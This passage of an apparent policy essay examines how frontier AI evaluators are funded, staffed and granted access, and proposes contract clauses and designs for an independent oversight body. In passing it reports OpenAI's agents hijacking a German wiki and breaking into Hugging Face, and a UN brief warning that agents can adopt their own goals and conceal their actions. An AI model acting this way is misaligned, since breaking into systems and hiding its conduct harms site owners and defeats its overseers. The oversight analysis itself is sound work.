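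Apollo's complaint shows the value of its right to discuss the limits on its work. Without that right, the public might have learned about the dispute only from the final report, after the four months were over. Chen's reply shows the risk of using it, since Apollo still needs OpenAI's goodwill to get anything more. A company can punish an evaluator by taking longer to answer its requests, without suing it or ending the pilot.

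### What Anthropic and the others have agreed to

The permanent access Anthropic has promised is better than a short visit because the company can't postpone an awkward project until the evaluators have left. Anthropic has also said that evaluators like METR may verify its safety practices as well as test its models. It is not yet clear how this will work when an evaluator finds something the company would rather keep private.

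The best evidence so far is METR's November report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. NPR reported that the findings worried people in the field and led some to call for new laws. METR's freedom to publish them is a good sign. But the findings could also impress investors, so the report is a weaker test of that freedom than one that found serious faults in the company's safety practices.

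Even permanent access may last only as long as the company wants it to. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for AI laws and described the steps Anthropic had already taken towards them as voluntary. The September statements from the leaders of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Musk's company also did not by themselves give any evaluator a right of access.

### Clauses to insist on

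Most of these problems are easier to prevent before an evaluator signs than to fix afterwards. An evaluator should ask for the following clauses, and readers can look for the signs that one has failed.

| Clause | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| The evaluator decides what to publish and when. The company has 30 days to comment, after which the evaluator may go ahead. | The report is finished, but the company is still reviewing it after the deadline |
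| The company may redact only for listed reasons, and an outsider chosen by both sides settles disputes | Most of the redactions concern unflattering findings |
| The evaluator may publish the contract, its refused requests and the number of redactions | The report describes the tests in detail but says little about their limits |
| Results on unreleased models become public after six months, with redactions for security | A report covers only released models, although the evaluator spent much of its time on others |
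| A list of models, records and systems forms part of the contract, with a deadline for answering requests | The company begins to call the agreed access "initial" or answers requests too late to be useful |
| Any willing employee may talk to the evaluator alone, under written rules, without punishment for following them | Employees stop answering, or a manager attends every interview |
| The evaluator may immediately warn regulators and people at risk about a serious danger | Staff ask the company's permission before giving a warning |
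| The company won't sue over honest findings and must give three months' notice before ending access | The company cancels a visit or replaces the evaluator soon after a harsh report |
| The board's safety committee gets the full report and replies in writing | Executives summarise the findings for the committee, or it never replies |

The periods of 30 days, three months and six months are suggestions, and an evaluator might accept longer ones for a complicated report. It should be more careful about clauses with no time limit. None of these signs proves that a company is suppressing criticism. Redactions may cluster around bad findings because security flaws are both embarrassing and dangerous to publish, so someone other than the company should check the redactions.

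If the company will agree to only some of these clauses, the right to warn people in danger should come first, since Olivieri's patients could not have waited for a published paper. The right to describe the limits of the inspection should come next. It keeps readers from mistaking a partial inspection for a complete one, though it doesn't reveal what the company is hiding. An evaluator that can't get either right should decline the work.

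If an evaluator refuses a company's terms, the company may choose a less demanding evaluator instead. Evaluators would have a stronger position if they agreed on minimum terms and negotiated together, as the campaigners against Nestlé did. OpenAI's evaluators evidently accepted different terms, although Transluce's chief executive and a member of METR's policy staff had signed the open letter two months earlier.

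An evaluator should also keep doing some work that doesn't depend on a company giving it access. Nolan describes an incident in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki site. The company had reportedly known about it for months, but the public found out from independent researchers. Transluce plans to continue its own public research and incident investigations alongside the pilot, so it will still have something to publish if OpenAI refuses to give it access again.

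## Who pays for and staffs the testing of frontier AI

An evaluator that turns down a company's terms still has to pay its staff, and people who can test a frontier AI model could often earn more by building one. Evaluators can't easily fund themselves through subscriptions, as Consumer Reports does, because few people would pay to read about a model's tendency to deceive its developers. Their money comes mostly from foundations, AI companies and governments, and some of the main donors have owned shares in the companies whose models are being tested.

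### Who ran the tests in 75 system cards

Developers usually publish a system card when they release a model. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, lists every evaluation cited in 75 public cards and traces each one to the organisation behind it and to that organisation's funders.

Developers had done 68% of the 519 mapped evaluations in-house, leaving about 166 for outsiders, or roughly two per card. The same outside evaluators turned up in different developers' cards, and some had taken money from the developers whose models they helped to test. Much of the outside funding came from the same few foundations, companies and governments, and it was significantly more concentrated than if funders had picked evaluators at random.

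Evaluators are likely to share funders more often than random choice would produce, though, because a foundation that worries about AI will support several of them, just as a cancer charity supports several cancer laboratories. The result shows that evaluators share funders, but it doesn't show that the funders influence them.

A count of evaluations gives an afternoon's test the same weight as a two-month investigation. Developers choose which tests to cite, so a test that went badly may be missing from the count. The researchers could trace only the ties that evaluators and funders disclose, so the true number of ties is probably higher.

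Outside evaluators also tend to specialise. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that Apollo Research mainly tests for deception and SecureBio for biological risks, while Transluce mainly uses methods that examine a model's internal workings. All the specialist organisations it identified were in the United States or Britain. If one of them lost its funding, the others could not quickly take over its work.

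### Five ways to fund an evaluator

METR accepts free model access from frontier AI companies but takes no money from them or their employees. Donations provide most of its income. Its listed supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding scheme housed at the conference organiser TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. METR has enough donors that it could probably survive losing any one of them, but outsiders can't be sure because the list doesn't include amounts.

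Some of these donors have had a stake in Anthropic. The company's May 2021 announcement of its first investment round lists Jaan Tallinn and Eric Schmidt, the co-founder of Schmidt Sciences. Jane Street invested in a later round. The announcements don't show who still holds shares.

Redwood Research, which investigated the Hugging Face break-in alongside METR, relies much more on one funder. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving helped Redwood get started and still finances it. Cari Tuna and her husband, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, set up Coefficient Giving, which used to be called Open Philanthropy. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that it has directed more than $8 billion to global health, animal welfare, AI safety and other causes since 2014.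 Open Philanthropy once recommended $10.7 million for Redwood over 18 months. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood now runs on a $36 million grant.

Large grants make a charity's income uneven. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter essay that draws on Redwood's tax filings, reports that Redwood's revenue was $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024. American charities often record a multi-year grant all at once, so a year with almost no revenue may fall between two grants. Redwood spent $2.9 million in 2024 and its assets had fallen to $6.5 million, enough for more than two years at that rate. By the formula for an NGO's reserves, it needed only about $2.2 million to replace a departing funder over 18 months. Redwood could therefore have survived a break with Coefficient, though it would have had to find another donor willing to pay for the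 same work.

Other evaluators sell services. Apollo charges companies a market price. Epoch AI is a research institute that studies AI trends and tests models, and its *Support us* describes income from both sales and donations. Epoch charges clients at least what industry consultants would and spends any profit mainly on public research. This pricing avoids subsidising clients, but the public research then depends partly on keeping them. Epoch also invests some of its funds in AI and chip companies, so it gains directly when their shares rise.

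Epoch promises to disclose any industry sponsorship, and has learned from experience why this matters. In 2024 OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, Epoch's set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models, and got access to a large share of the problems and solutions. Epoch's contract kept it from revealing the sponsorship until December, when OpenAI announced a high score for its own model. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know who was paying, and Epoch later said it should have insisted on telling them.

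AI companies sometimes fund outside critics more directly. In July 2024 Anthropic offered to pay outside organisations to build new tests and listed the kinds it most wanted, which would give the company a large say in what they tested. AI companies also support institutes such as the Youth AI Safety Institute. Such an institute faces much the same risk as the Munich ethics institute that Facebook paid for, unless its funders have committed to several years of funding and can't withdraw it early.

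Government institutes depend on ministers rather than AI companies. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* says that since November 2023 Britain has built one of the world's largest teams for testing AI safety. A company can't cut these testers' salaries, but ministers can change what they study. In February 2025 the government changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The government announced a partnership with Anthropic on the same day. A government that wants AI companies to invest in its country also has a reason to keep them happy.

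### Pledged shares after Anthropic's listing

Anthropic sold its first shares to the public in November 2026 for $83 each, and the sale put a market price on some very large promises to charity. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, describes three of them:

- Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, 5% of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund that it wholly owns.
- About half of Anthropic's staff take part in a scheme for donating shares. For each share they pledge, the company adds three if they have worked there longer and one if they are newer. By one estimate they have pledged $23 billion, which would bring in another $53 billion from the company.
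- The seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their own shares. Anthropic's filing with the US financial regulator calls these pledges voluntary and revocable.

An employee on the higher rate who pledges 1,000 shares therefore sends 4,000 shares to charity. These are worth $332,000 at $83 a share and $480,000 at $120. The price was roughly $120 on 4 December, when *Fortune* reported that the shares stood about 45% above the offer price. The table applies the same calculation to all the pledges. The figures for $120, and the founders' figure for 23 November, assume that the number of pledged shares has not changed.

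| Share price | Fund, employees' pledges and company match | Founders' pledge |
|---|---|---|
| $83 (offer price) | $136 billion | $112 billion |
| $87.64 (23 November) | $144 billion | $118 billion |
| $120 (early December) | $198 billion | $162 billion |

In late October, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) estimated the pledge's value from the company's last private share price. The pledge roughly doubled in value in six weeks, although the founders had not promised any more shares.

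The Public Benefit Fund is tied even more closely to the share price. Anthropic's board can add another 2% of the company to the fund for every 50% rise in value above a baseline, reportedly the offer price. It could first do so at about $124.50 a share, when 2% of the company would be worth about $42 billion. If the board added the full 2%, a share price rise of less than 4%, from $120 to $124.50, would increase the fund by about 45%, from $102 billion to $148 billion.

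Most of this money isn't available yet, because insiders usually have to wait before selling their shares after a listing. Most of Anthropic's shareholders must wait up to 180 days, until about 17 May 2027, and the founders must hold some of their shares for up to 365 days, until 18 November 2027. Both periods can end earlier, after the company reports certain quarterly results. Employees may also put their shares in a donor-advised fund, an account from which the donor recommends grants. The law sets no deadline for spending this money, so working charities may not receive it for years.

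Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares, according to Stan. Much of that will presumably go to causes like global health, and nobody knows how much will reach evaluators. If 1% went to testing AI, that would be $400 million a year, nearly 140 times what Redwood spent in 2024.

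METR's rules bar Anthropic employees from donating to it but may not keep out all of their money. An employee could give to a pooled fund whose managers choose the recipients. METR lists Longview Philanthropy's pooled funds among its supporters, and its published rule doesn't clearly cover gifts that arrive this way. Former Anthropic employees also seem free to give directly.

Suppose an evaluator gets 40% of its income from donors who hold nearly all their wealth in Anthropic shares and give away a fixed fraction of it each year. A 45% rise in the share price would raise the evaluator's income by 18%, and a harsh report that took 10% off the share price would lower it by 4%. But if the report offended these donors so much that they stopped giving, the evaluator would lose 40% of its income. An evaluator funded this way therefore has much more reason to worry about offending its donors than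 about lowering the share price.

The share price is a bigger danger in a crash, because evaluators with similar donors would all lose income at once. This happened in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been a major donor to AI safety, and *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates that about $32 million a year in grants disappeared. If an AI disaster caused the next crash, evaluators would lose funding when the public most needed them.

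### Staff who know each other

In late November, Bak-Coleman alleged that evaluators with such ties may have created only an appearance of independence. He charted the links that the 12 members of the AI Evaluator Forum have to AI companies and charities. One of his examples is Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, an organisation that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies. Hedley had advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and had run the AI programme at Longview, which funds evaluators. Another is Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member who was a founding adviser to Transluce.

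Bak-Coleman's argument is about how the arrangement looks to the public, and he does not accuse these people of bias. He notes that a few members, such as the Center for Democracy and Technology, are largely outside this network. He asks whether putting a charity between a billionaire and an evaluator removes the billionaire's influence, and points to the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World as a parallel.

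A career like Hedley's also has advantages, because someone who has worked at OpenAI knows what to ask for. But evaluators in a small circle may be slow to criticise one another. If METR's tests had a serious flaw, the people best qualified to notice would be at places like Transluce and Redwood, and some of them share donors or former colleagues with METR. A wider mix of backgrounds would help even if every evaluator were honest.

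One of the closest ties links Coefficient to Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company's technical staff in January 2025, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. The essay found no evidence that his job had affected Coefficient's grants. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, its page about the grant disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei, whose brother Dario then worked at OpenAI.

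That grant shows Coefficient was already paying for work on AI safety four years before Anthropic existed, so its interest in AI risk can't have come from its founders' Anthropic shares. Philip Morris, by contrast, had sold cigarettes for more than a century before it paid for research on smoking. But Coefficient's grant also made it a backer of a company that its grantees now examine, and a funder may be reluctant to learn that it helped to create a danger.

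### The UN's scientific panel

In August 2025 the United Nations set up a 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* quotes the Secretary-General, António Guterres, calling it "fully independent", and reports that its members include a senior director at Google DeepMind and a scientist at Microsoft. The co-chairs are the journalist Maria Ressa and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Bengio is also co-president of LawZero, according to the UN's *Panel Members*. LawZero is a non-profit that tries to build safer AI, and its first donors in 2025 included Tallinn and Open Philanthropy.

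In July 2026 five researchers at a Swedish university complained that the UN Scientific Panel on AI had not shown how it protected its independence (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*). They noted that the panel named its funders as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money comes from the technology industry, but did not disclose the amounts or conditions of their funding. It also published no declarations of its members' interests. The researchers called this "not evidence of capture" and said they did not doubt the members' integrity. They pointed out that the European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable public database.

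Tucker and colleagues also complained that the panel's report relied heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them for its claims about what AI can do, even though it warned that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems. Declaring interests would not solve this problem, because a panel that refused all company money could still depend largely on the companies' own figures.

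Governments share the blame for the missing rules. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* explains that the resolution creating the panel did not specify how the panel would settle its working methods, because governments couldn't agree on detailed principles. At the UN's climate panel, all member states meet to set such rules, including those on conflicts of interest.

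On 21 September the panel published its first thematic brief, on the Hugging Face break-in by OpenAI's agents. The UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the unfavourable findings. The panel saw the neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson. It also warned that current training methods can lead AI agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do.

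Four days later, Ahmed (2026) reported in the British outlet Byline Times that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigation was headlined *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*. These ties don't mean that the brief was biased, but the panel would have been in a stronger position if it had published its members' ties in July, when Tucker and colleagues asked for them.

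The brief's criticism of OpenAI is limited evidence of independence, because a donor with Anthropic shares might welcome criticism of a competitor. The warning about training methods is better evidence, because Anthropic trains its models in broadly similar ways.

### Attacks from opposite sides

Opponents of AI regulation make some of the same points about money, but with a different aim. The Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) describes a self-reinforcing cycle in which safety organisations publicise alarming incidents, donors pay for journalism about them, and public fear gives evaluators more power. The foundation campaigns against online censorship and fears that people who once policed speech on social media will use "safety" to control what AI models may output.

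The article is right that evaluators benefit when the public is frightened enough to demand more evaluation, and readers should bear that in mind when a report is alarming. Evaluators could also gain power over speech if a law let them decide which answers were safe. But the article also attacks METR's chief executive for favouring open borders, which has no bearing on whether METR measures AI models accurately. It calls METR Anthropic's favoured evaluator and objects to its work with RAND, a research organisation that gets over half of its funding from the US government. These ties should be disclosed, but they could influence METR in different directions.

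People who think AI development should stop have the opposite objection. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* argues that evaluators assume a company may keep developing a system until somebody proves it dangerous, when the company should have to prove it safe. On this view, an evaluator can report every fault honestly and still help the industry, because its presence makes continued development look responsible.

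Funders can affect which view gets heard, even though this objection has little to do with anyone's shares. Donors will pay for the work they favor, whether that is testing or protests for a ban. Kalkar and colleagues warn of both industry and ideological capture, and say that evaluation has a narrow purpose because the companies control its terms. Attacks from both sides don't prove that evaluators have found a sensible middle position, since both sets of critics could be right about different faults.

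### What evaluators can say in their defence

Evaluators' best defence of their independence is that they publish findings companies dislike. SaferAI, which rates AI companies on how they manage risk, has lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 and then to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* names Tallinn, the early Anthropic investor, as SaferAI's main funder, so the lower scores are some evidence that he doesn't control the ratings. But Anthropic still ranked first among the 12 companies SaferAI rated. A biased rater could lower every company's score and still keep its favourite on top, and outsiders would have to check the published method to rule this out.

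Former company employees can be harsh too. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Steven Adler, who worked on safety at OpenAI and co-founded Guidelight with Hedley, as saying that "Anthropic is absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". Adler has also publicly criticised OpenAI, so his remark is hard to dismiss as an attack on a competitor. Nolan also describes an open break between Anthropic and several prominent safety researchers before the listing, so people from the same social circle evidently don't always protect one another.

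Harsh findings are stronger evidence of an evaluator's independence from companies than of its independence from donors. Many of these donors give because they think AI is dangerous, so a report that AI is dangerous is unlikely to upset them. An outsider could better test independence from donors by looking for findings that a feared risk was much smaller than the donors had believed, and checking whether the evaluator published them as prominently as its warnings.

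Pollard reports a spokesperson's statement that the donors Tuna and Moskovitz, who invested early in Anthropic, moved their shares to a non-profit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally. The couple have not named the non-profit, though doing so would have little downside for them, so outsiders can't tell whether it has sold the shares or might one day use them to fund evaluators.

Coefficient is also becoming less dependent on the couple. In an interview published by Stanford PACS, the university's centre on philanthropy, Tuna said it had directed over $200 million from other donors in 2025. Having more donors would do little to protect Redwood if Coefficient's programme officers lost interest in it, because the same staff recommend the grants whoever supplies the money.

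Defenders also say that nobody else will pay. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropy unpredictable and insufficient, though it says donors have helped fill the gap. Kalkar and colleagues describe outside evaluators as short of money, staff and information. Today, an evaluator that refused every donor with AI shares might have to close, and the public would then know only what the companies chose to publish.

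This is a good reason to accept imperfect funding for now, but not to keep the details private or stop looking for other donors. METR has shown that an evaluator can raise money from older foundations such as Pew and Packard, whose fortunes came from oil and computers long before frontier AI companies existed.

The delay before Anthropic's employees can sell their shares gives outsiders a rare chance to test how money affects critics. Until May 2027, outsiders can record what each evaluator says about the company and which subjects it does and doesn't cover. They can then compare these records with what the same evaluators publish after the employees' gifts arrive.

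## Designing a body to oversee frontier AI companies

Donors, companies and governments each pay for some of the testing of frontier AI, and any of them can stop paying. Legislators, researchers and campaigners have proposed more durable arrangements, which differ in who controls the money and the work.

| Design | Who pays | Who appoints its leaders | Who assigns the work | Who can close it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
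| Government institute | Taxpayers | Ministers | The institute or its minister | Ministers, unless a law protects it |
| Licensed private verifiers | The company under assessment | The verifier's owners or board | The company | The regulator, by revoking the licence |
| Common fund | AI companies together | An independent non-profit | The fund | The companies, if they pay voluntarily |
| Independent non-profits | Mostly donors | Their own boards | The non-profit, if a company lets it in | Donors |

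The non-profits already exist, but they generally have no legal right to inspect a company.

### Government institutes

The US Commerce Department has a Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Secretary Howard Lutnick created it, so a later secretary could presumably abolish it. A bipartisan bill would give it a basis in law.

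Two other proposals, neither yet adopted, would give the government a larger role. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal want compulsory testing of the most powerful models by the Department of Energy before release (Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). In October 2026 Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework that includes federal testing (Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026)).

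Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports, signed a September letter asking the Senate for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits.

Ministers can redirect a government tester, as British ministers did with the country's AI institute. A government can also pay others to run tests. O'Brien, Chan and colleagues distinguish four ways to develop evaluations: the government can do the work itself, work with contractors, give grants to outside organisations or leave it to the companies.

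### Licensed verifiers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the main federal proposal for private inspectors. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would license "independent verification organizations". A developer with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire one.

The verifier would judge whether the company was keeping the risk of catastrophe acceptable. It could demand unredacted records and talk to staff. At least every six months, it would report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, so the company couldn't hide a bad report from the regulator. The company would have to publish a redacted copy within 30 days. Companies that broke these rules would face fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation.

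However, the company would still choose its own verifier, as polluting plants chose their auditors under Gujarat's old system. To limit the harm from this, the bill would let the Under Secretary order another assessment to check a verifier's findings, much as in the Gujarat experiment. A verifier would also lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be too risky, unless it had warned of the problem and the company had ignored it. But Gujarat's auditors could lose their certificates too, and many still falsified their readings.

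Second assessments would also be less informative than in Gujarat. A second engineer can check a chimney's smoke by measuring it again. Under the bill, however, a risk is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh it, and two honest verifiers may disagree about whether a medical advance is worth a small chance of disaster. A lenient verifier could then pass off its leniency as a difference of opinion. Licensed verifiers would be immune from most lawsuits over a disaster, so they would have one less reason to be careful.

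Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, called the bill a meaningful step but argued that oversight would begin too late without truly independent verification and records made as events happen. OpenAI backs the bill, according to CBS News (*OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). Its support may be sincere, but a large developer also has reasons to prefer choosing its own inspector and facing one national law. The bill would override closely related state laws, including those of California, New York and Illinois, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

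The bill went to two House committees on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

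Some states have moved faster:

- **Illinois** has passed a law requiring developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to hire an independent auditor from 2028. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026)). But the auditor checks whether a company follows its own standards, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), so a company with a vague safety plan could pass easily.
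- **California** enacted SB 813 in September 2026. A state agency has until 2028 to set criteria for verifiers, who may charge the companies they assess a market rate but not a fee that depends on the result. No company has to hire one (GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026)).
- **Virginia** has ordered a study of whether to set up such a system (Fathom (2026)).

### The EU's code of practice

In July 2025, the European Union published a code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Tech Policy Press notes that the code sets out when a model needs an independent assessment. Signatories agree to have qualified outside evaluators test models that could cause very large-scale harm.

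A company can skip the outside tests if its model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be acceptably safe. It can also skip them if it searched early and found nobody qualified, though it must then account for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. The company does the searching and makes the choice, so one that dislikes inspection has little reason to search hard.

### A common fund

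Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie proposed a different arrangement in Tech Policy Press in 2025. AI companies would each pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, or about $10 million to $50 million a year for a top company. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose and pay the assessors, and rotate them between companies.

Koivula and Tlaie compare oversight of frontier AI companies to Germany's TÜV inspection bodies. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect boilers. They had reason to pay for strict inspectors because an exploding boiler could wreck their own factories. AI companies have less reason to do so, since a dangerous model may mostly harm people outside the company.

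The proposal has no legal force, so a company could leave the fund after a harsh report. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry association, should start the fund. The Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes its members' use of outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves the decision to the companies. A compulsory levy would keep the useful part of the proposal, that companies pay for assessments without choosing the assessors.

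### How much an audit can establish

Two audits may sound alike even if one auditor read only what the company supplied and the other searched its systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit deserves:

- **AAL-1** is the best of current practice. Auditors depend heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about a particular system. The paper recommends this level as a baseline for all frontier AI.
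- **AAL-2** needs more access to private information and less reliance on the company's statements, and it covers risks across the whole company. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- **AAL-3 and AAL-4** are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

The paper treats auditor independence as a separate principle. Auditors should disclose their financial relationships, and people should wait before moving between the industry and auditing in either direction. Standard terms of engagement should stop companies from seeking out lenient auditors. The paper does not rule out payment by the audited company but calls for urgent work on alternatives. It also proposes a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees American accounting firms, with the power to withdraw auditors' accreditation.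 Some of the paper's contributors work for evaluators that would gain from more auditing, though those evaluators would also have to follow these rules.

An auditor needs both independence and access. Without enough access, even an auditor with no ties to a company could be misled, like the institute that reported honestly on doctored pesticide data. An audit report should therefore include the assurance level alongside the auditor's ties. It should also include an expiry date for its conclusions, since the company may change the model within days.

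### Whether companies act on the findings

Even an excellent audit does little good if the company ignores it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, identified 1,120 findings about frontier models in 449 evaluation reports. It classed 211 of them as unfavourable and about a possible safety hazard in an identifiable company's models, and 179 met its criteria for significant risk.

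The researchers found no specific and proportionate public response to 154 (86%) of those 179 findings. A response counted only if the company announced a particular remedy, such as a new safeguard, and linked it to the finding. Governments took up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case led to binding action.

Companies may have fixed some of the other problems quietly or without crediting the evaluator. The 86% therefore reflects only what outsiders can see. Companies may have ignored a much smaller share of the findings, but the public can't credit them for repairs it doesn't know about.

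Companies may get credit anyway, which is one of the objections in *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*. The essay quotes Britain's AI institute as saying that its evaluations do not comprehensively assess a system's safety. A company can still tell customers that the institute tested its model, and many will take that to mean the model is safe.

According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version of California's SB 813 would have had courts presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless a person harmed by the model proved otherwise. Legislators dropped that presumption. Under the final law, an audit counts as evidence but does not settle the case.

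The Belfer figures support the essay's objection, but they also show what evaluators contribute, since the public might not otherwise know about many of those hazards. An oversight body can reduce the unearned credit by never declaring a model safe, publishing each finding next to the company's response, and barring companies from using its name in advertising.

### Watchdogs that rivals can replace

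*Tripartism* (1991), by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, addresses the problem of regulators who are too friendly with the companies they oversee. It describes a repeated game in which a company can obey the law or evade it, and a regulator can be flexible or punish every fault. Both do best over time if the company obeys and the regulator is flexible, because constant prosecution is expensive and makes companies defensive. But flexibility works best when the same people deal with each other for years, which also makes it easier for the company to capture the regulator.

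Ayres and Braithwaite proposed giving a public-interest group the right to see everything the regulator saw, join the negotiations, and take the company to court if the regulator would not. A company would then have to win over the group as well as the regulator. Since the group could also be captured, they wanted a rival to be able to replace it if it became too friendly with the company. They recognised that a zealous group could ruin useful cooperation between the regulator and the company.

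Fathom, which campaigns for independent verifiers, argues for a "competitive market" of them under the FRONTIER Act. Whether competition makes verifiers stricter depends on who chooses them. In Chile, vehicle testing stations passed more polluting cars when drivers could go to a rival station. If AI companies choose among competing verifiers, lenient verifiers will tend to win business. Competition should make verifiers stricter if a public body chooses them and public-interest groups can challenge the choice.

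Using several evaluators also helps only if they don't all depend on the same people. Suppose each of three evaluators has a 30% chance of leaving out a serious fault. If their reasons are unrelated, the chance that all three leave it out is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 3%. If all three are afraid of losing access to the same company, that chance could be as high as 30%. OpenAI's four embedded pilots are closer to the second case, because OpenAI sets the terms of access for all of them.

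Sharing information with more people increases the risk of leaks. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests letting only part of an audit team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. One or two specialists from a public-interest group could work under the same terms.

### A body with a $60 million budget

Suppose a country has five frontier AI companies, which spend $48 billion, $30 billion, $24 billion, $12 billion and $6 billion a year on AI. At the common fund's rate of 0.05%, they would pay levies of $24 million, $15 million, $12 million, $6 million and $3 million, or $60 million in all. The law sets the rate for five years, and the body collects the money itself.

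| Use | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| 15 assessments at $2 million each | $30 million |
| Repeats of three assessments by a different evaluator | $6 million |
| Computing and secure rooms | $8 million |
| Public-interest groups' specialists | $4 million |
| Staff, board and lawyers | $6 million |
| Reserve | $6 million |

The reserve grows to $18 million in three years. That is enough to replace the largest payer's payments for 18 months, by the formula for an NGO's reserves.

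Each company gets three assessments a year, covering dangerous abilities, security and management. The body keeps a list of three evaluators for each subject and holds a separate lottery for each one. It leaves out anyone with a disqualifying tie, and no evaluator assesses the same company for more than two years in a row. Fees are the same whatever the evaluator finds. A second lottery picks the three assessments to repeat.

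The board has 11 members with six-year terms:

| Seats | Members | Who appoints them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | AI company staff | The five companies, with one vote each |
| 3 | Consumer, worker and civil liberties groups | The groups |
| 3 | Scientists with no AI company income in the past four years | National scientific academies |
| 2 | Inspectors from other industries | Their professional bodies |
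| 1 | A government official | The minister |

The board decides by simple majority, so a minority can't block a change. It approves budgets and the list of evaluators but has no vote on findings. Board members from companies leave the room when the board discusses a particular company. Public-interest groups can see the evidence and ask the board to repeat an assessment or replace an evaluator. Companies can report errors but can't ask for an evaluator to be replaced.

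Evaluators may not assess a company within a year of working for it, or join it within a year of assessing it.

Reports follow a timetable partly borrowed from the FRONTIER Act. The company gets 14 days to reply to each finding and request redactions, and an outside arbiter then has seven days to rule on the redactions. The body publishes the report on day 30, even if the model is still unreleased. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that OpenAI, by contrast, let evaluators publish without its approval only if they independently tested a released model. On day 90 the body publishes an evaluator-checked list of what the company has fixed.

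### Four failures

**The largest payer leaves.** The body loses $24 million a year but saves $7.2 million, because it no longer assesses that company and has fewer assessments to repeat. If it closes the remaining gap steadily over 18 months, it needs $16.8 million × 1.5 × ½ = $12.6 million. A full reserve of $18 million covers this, but the $6 million set aside by the end of the first year does not. The law should charge the companies another 0.015% at the start to raise the full reserve at once. It should also let the rate rise automatically to as much as 0.075%, so that the other four companies can eventually make up the gap. A company that only moves its training abroad should still pay and accept inspection if it wants to sell in the country.

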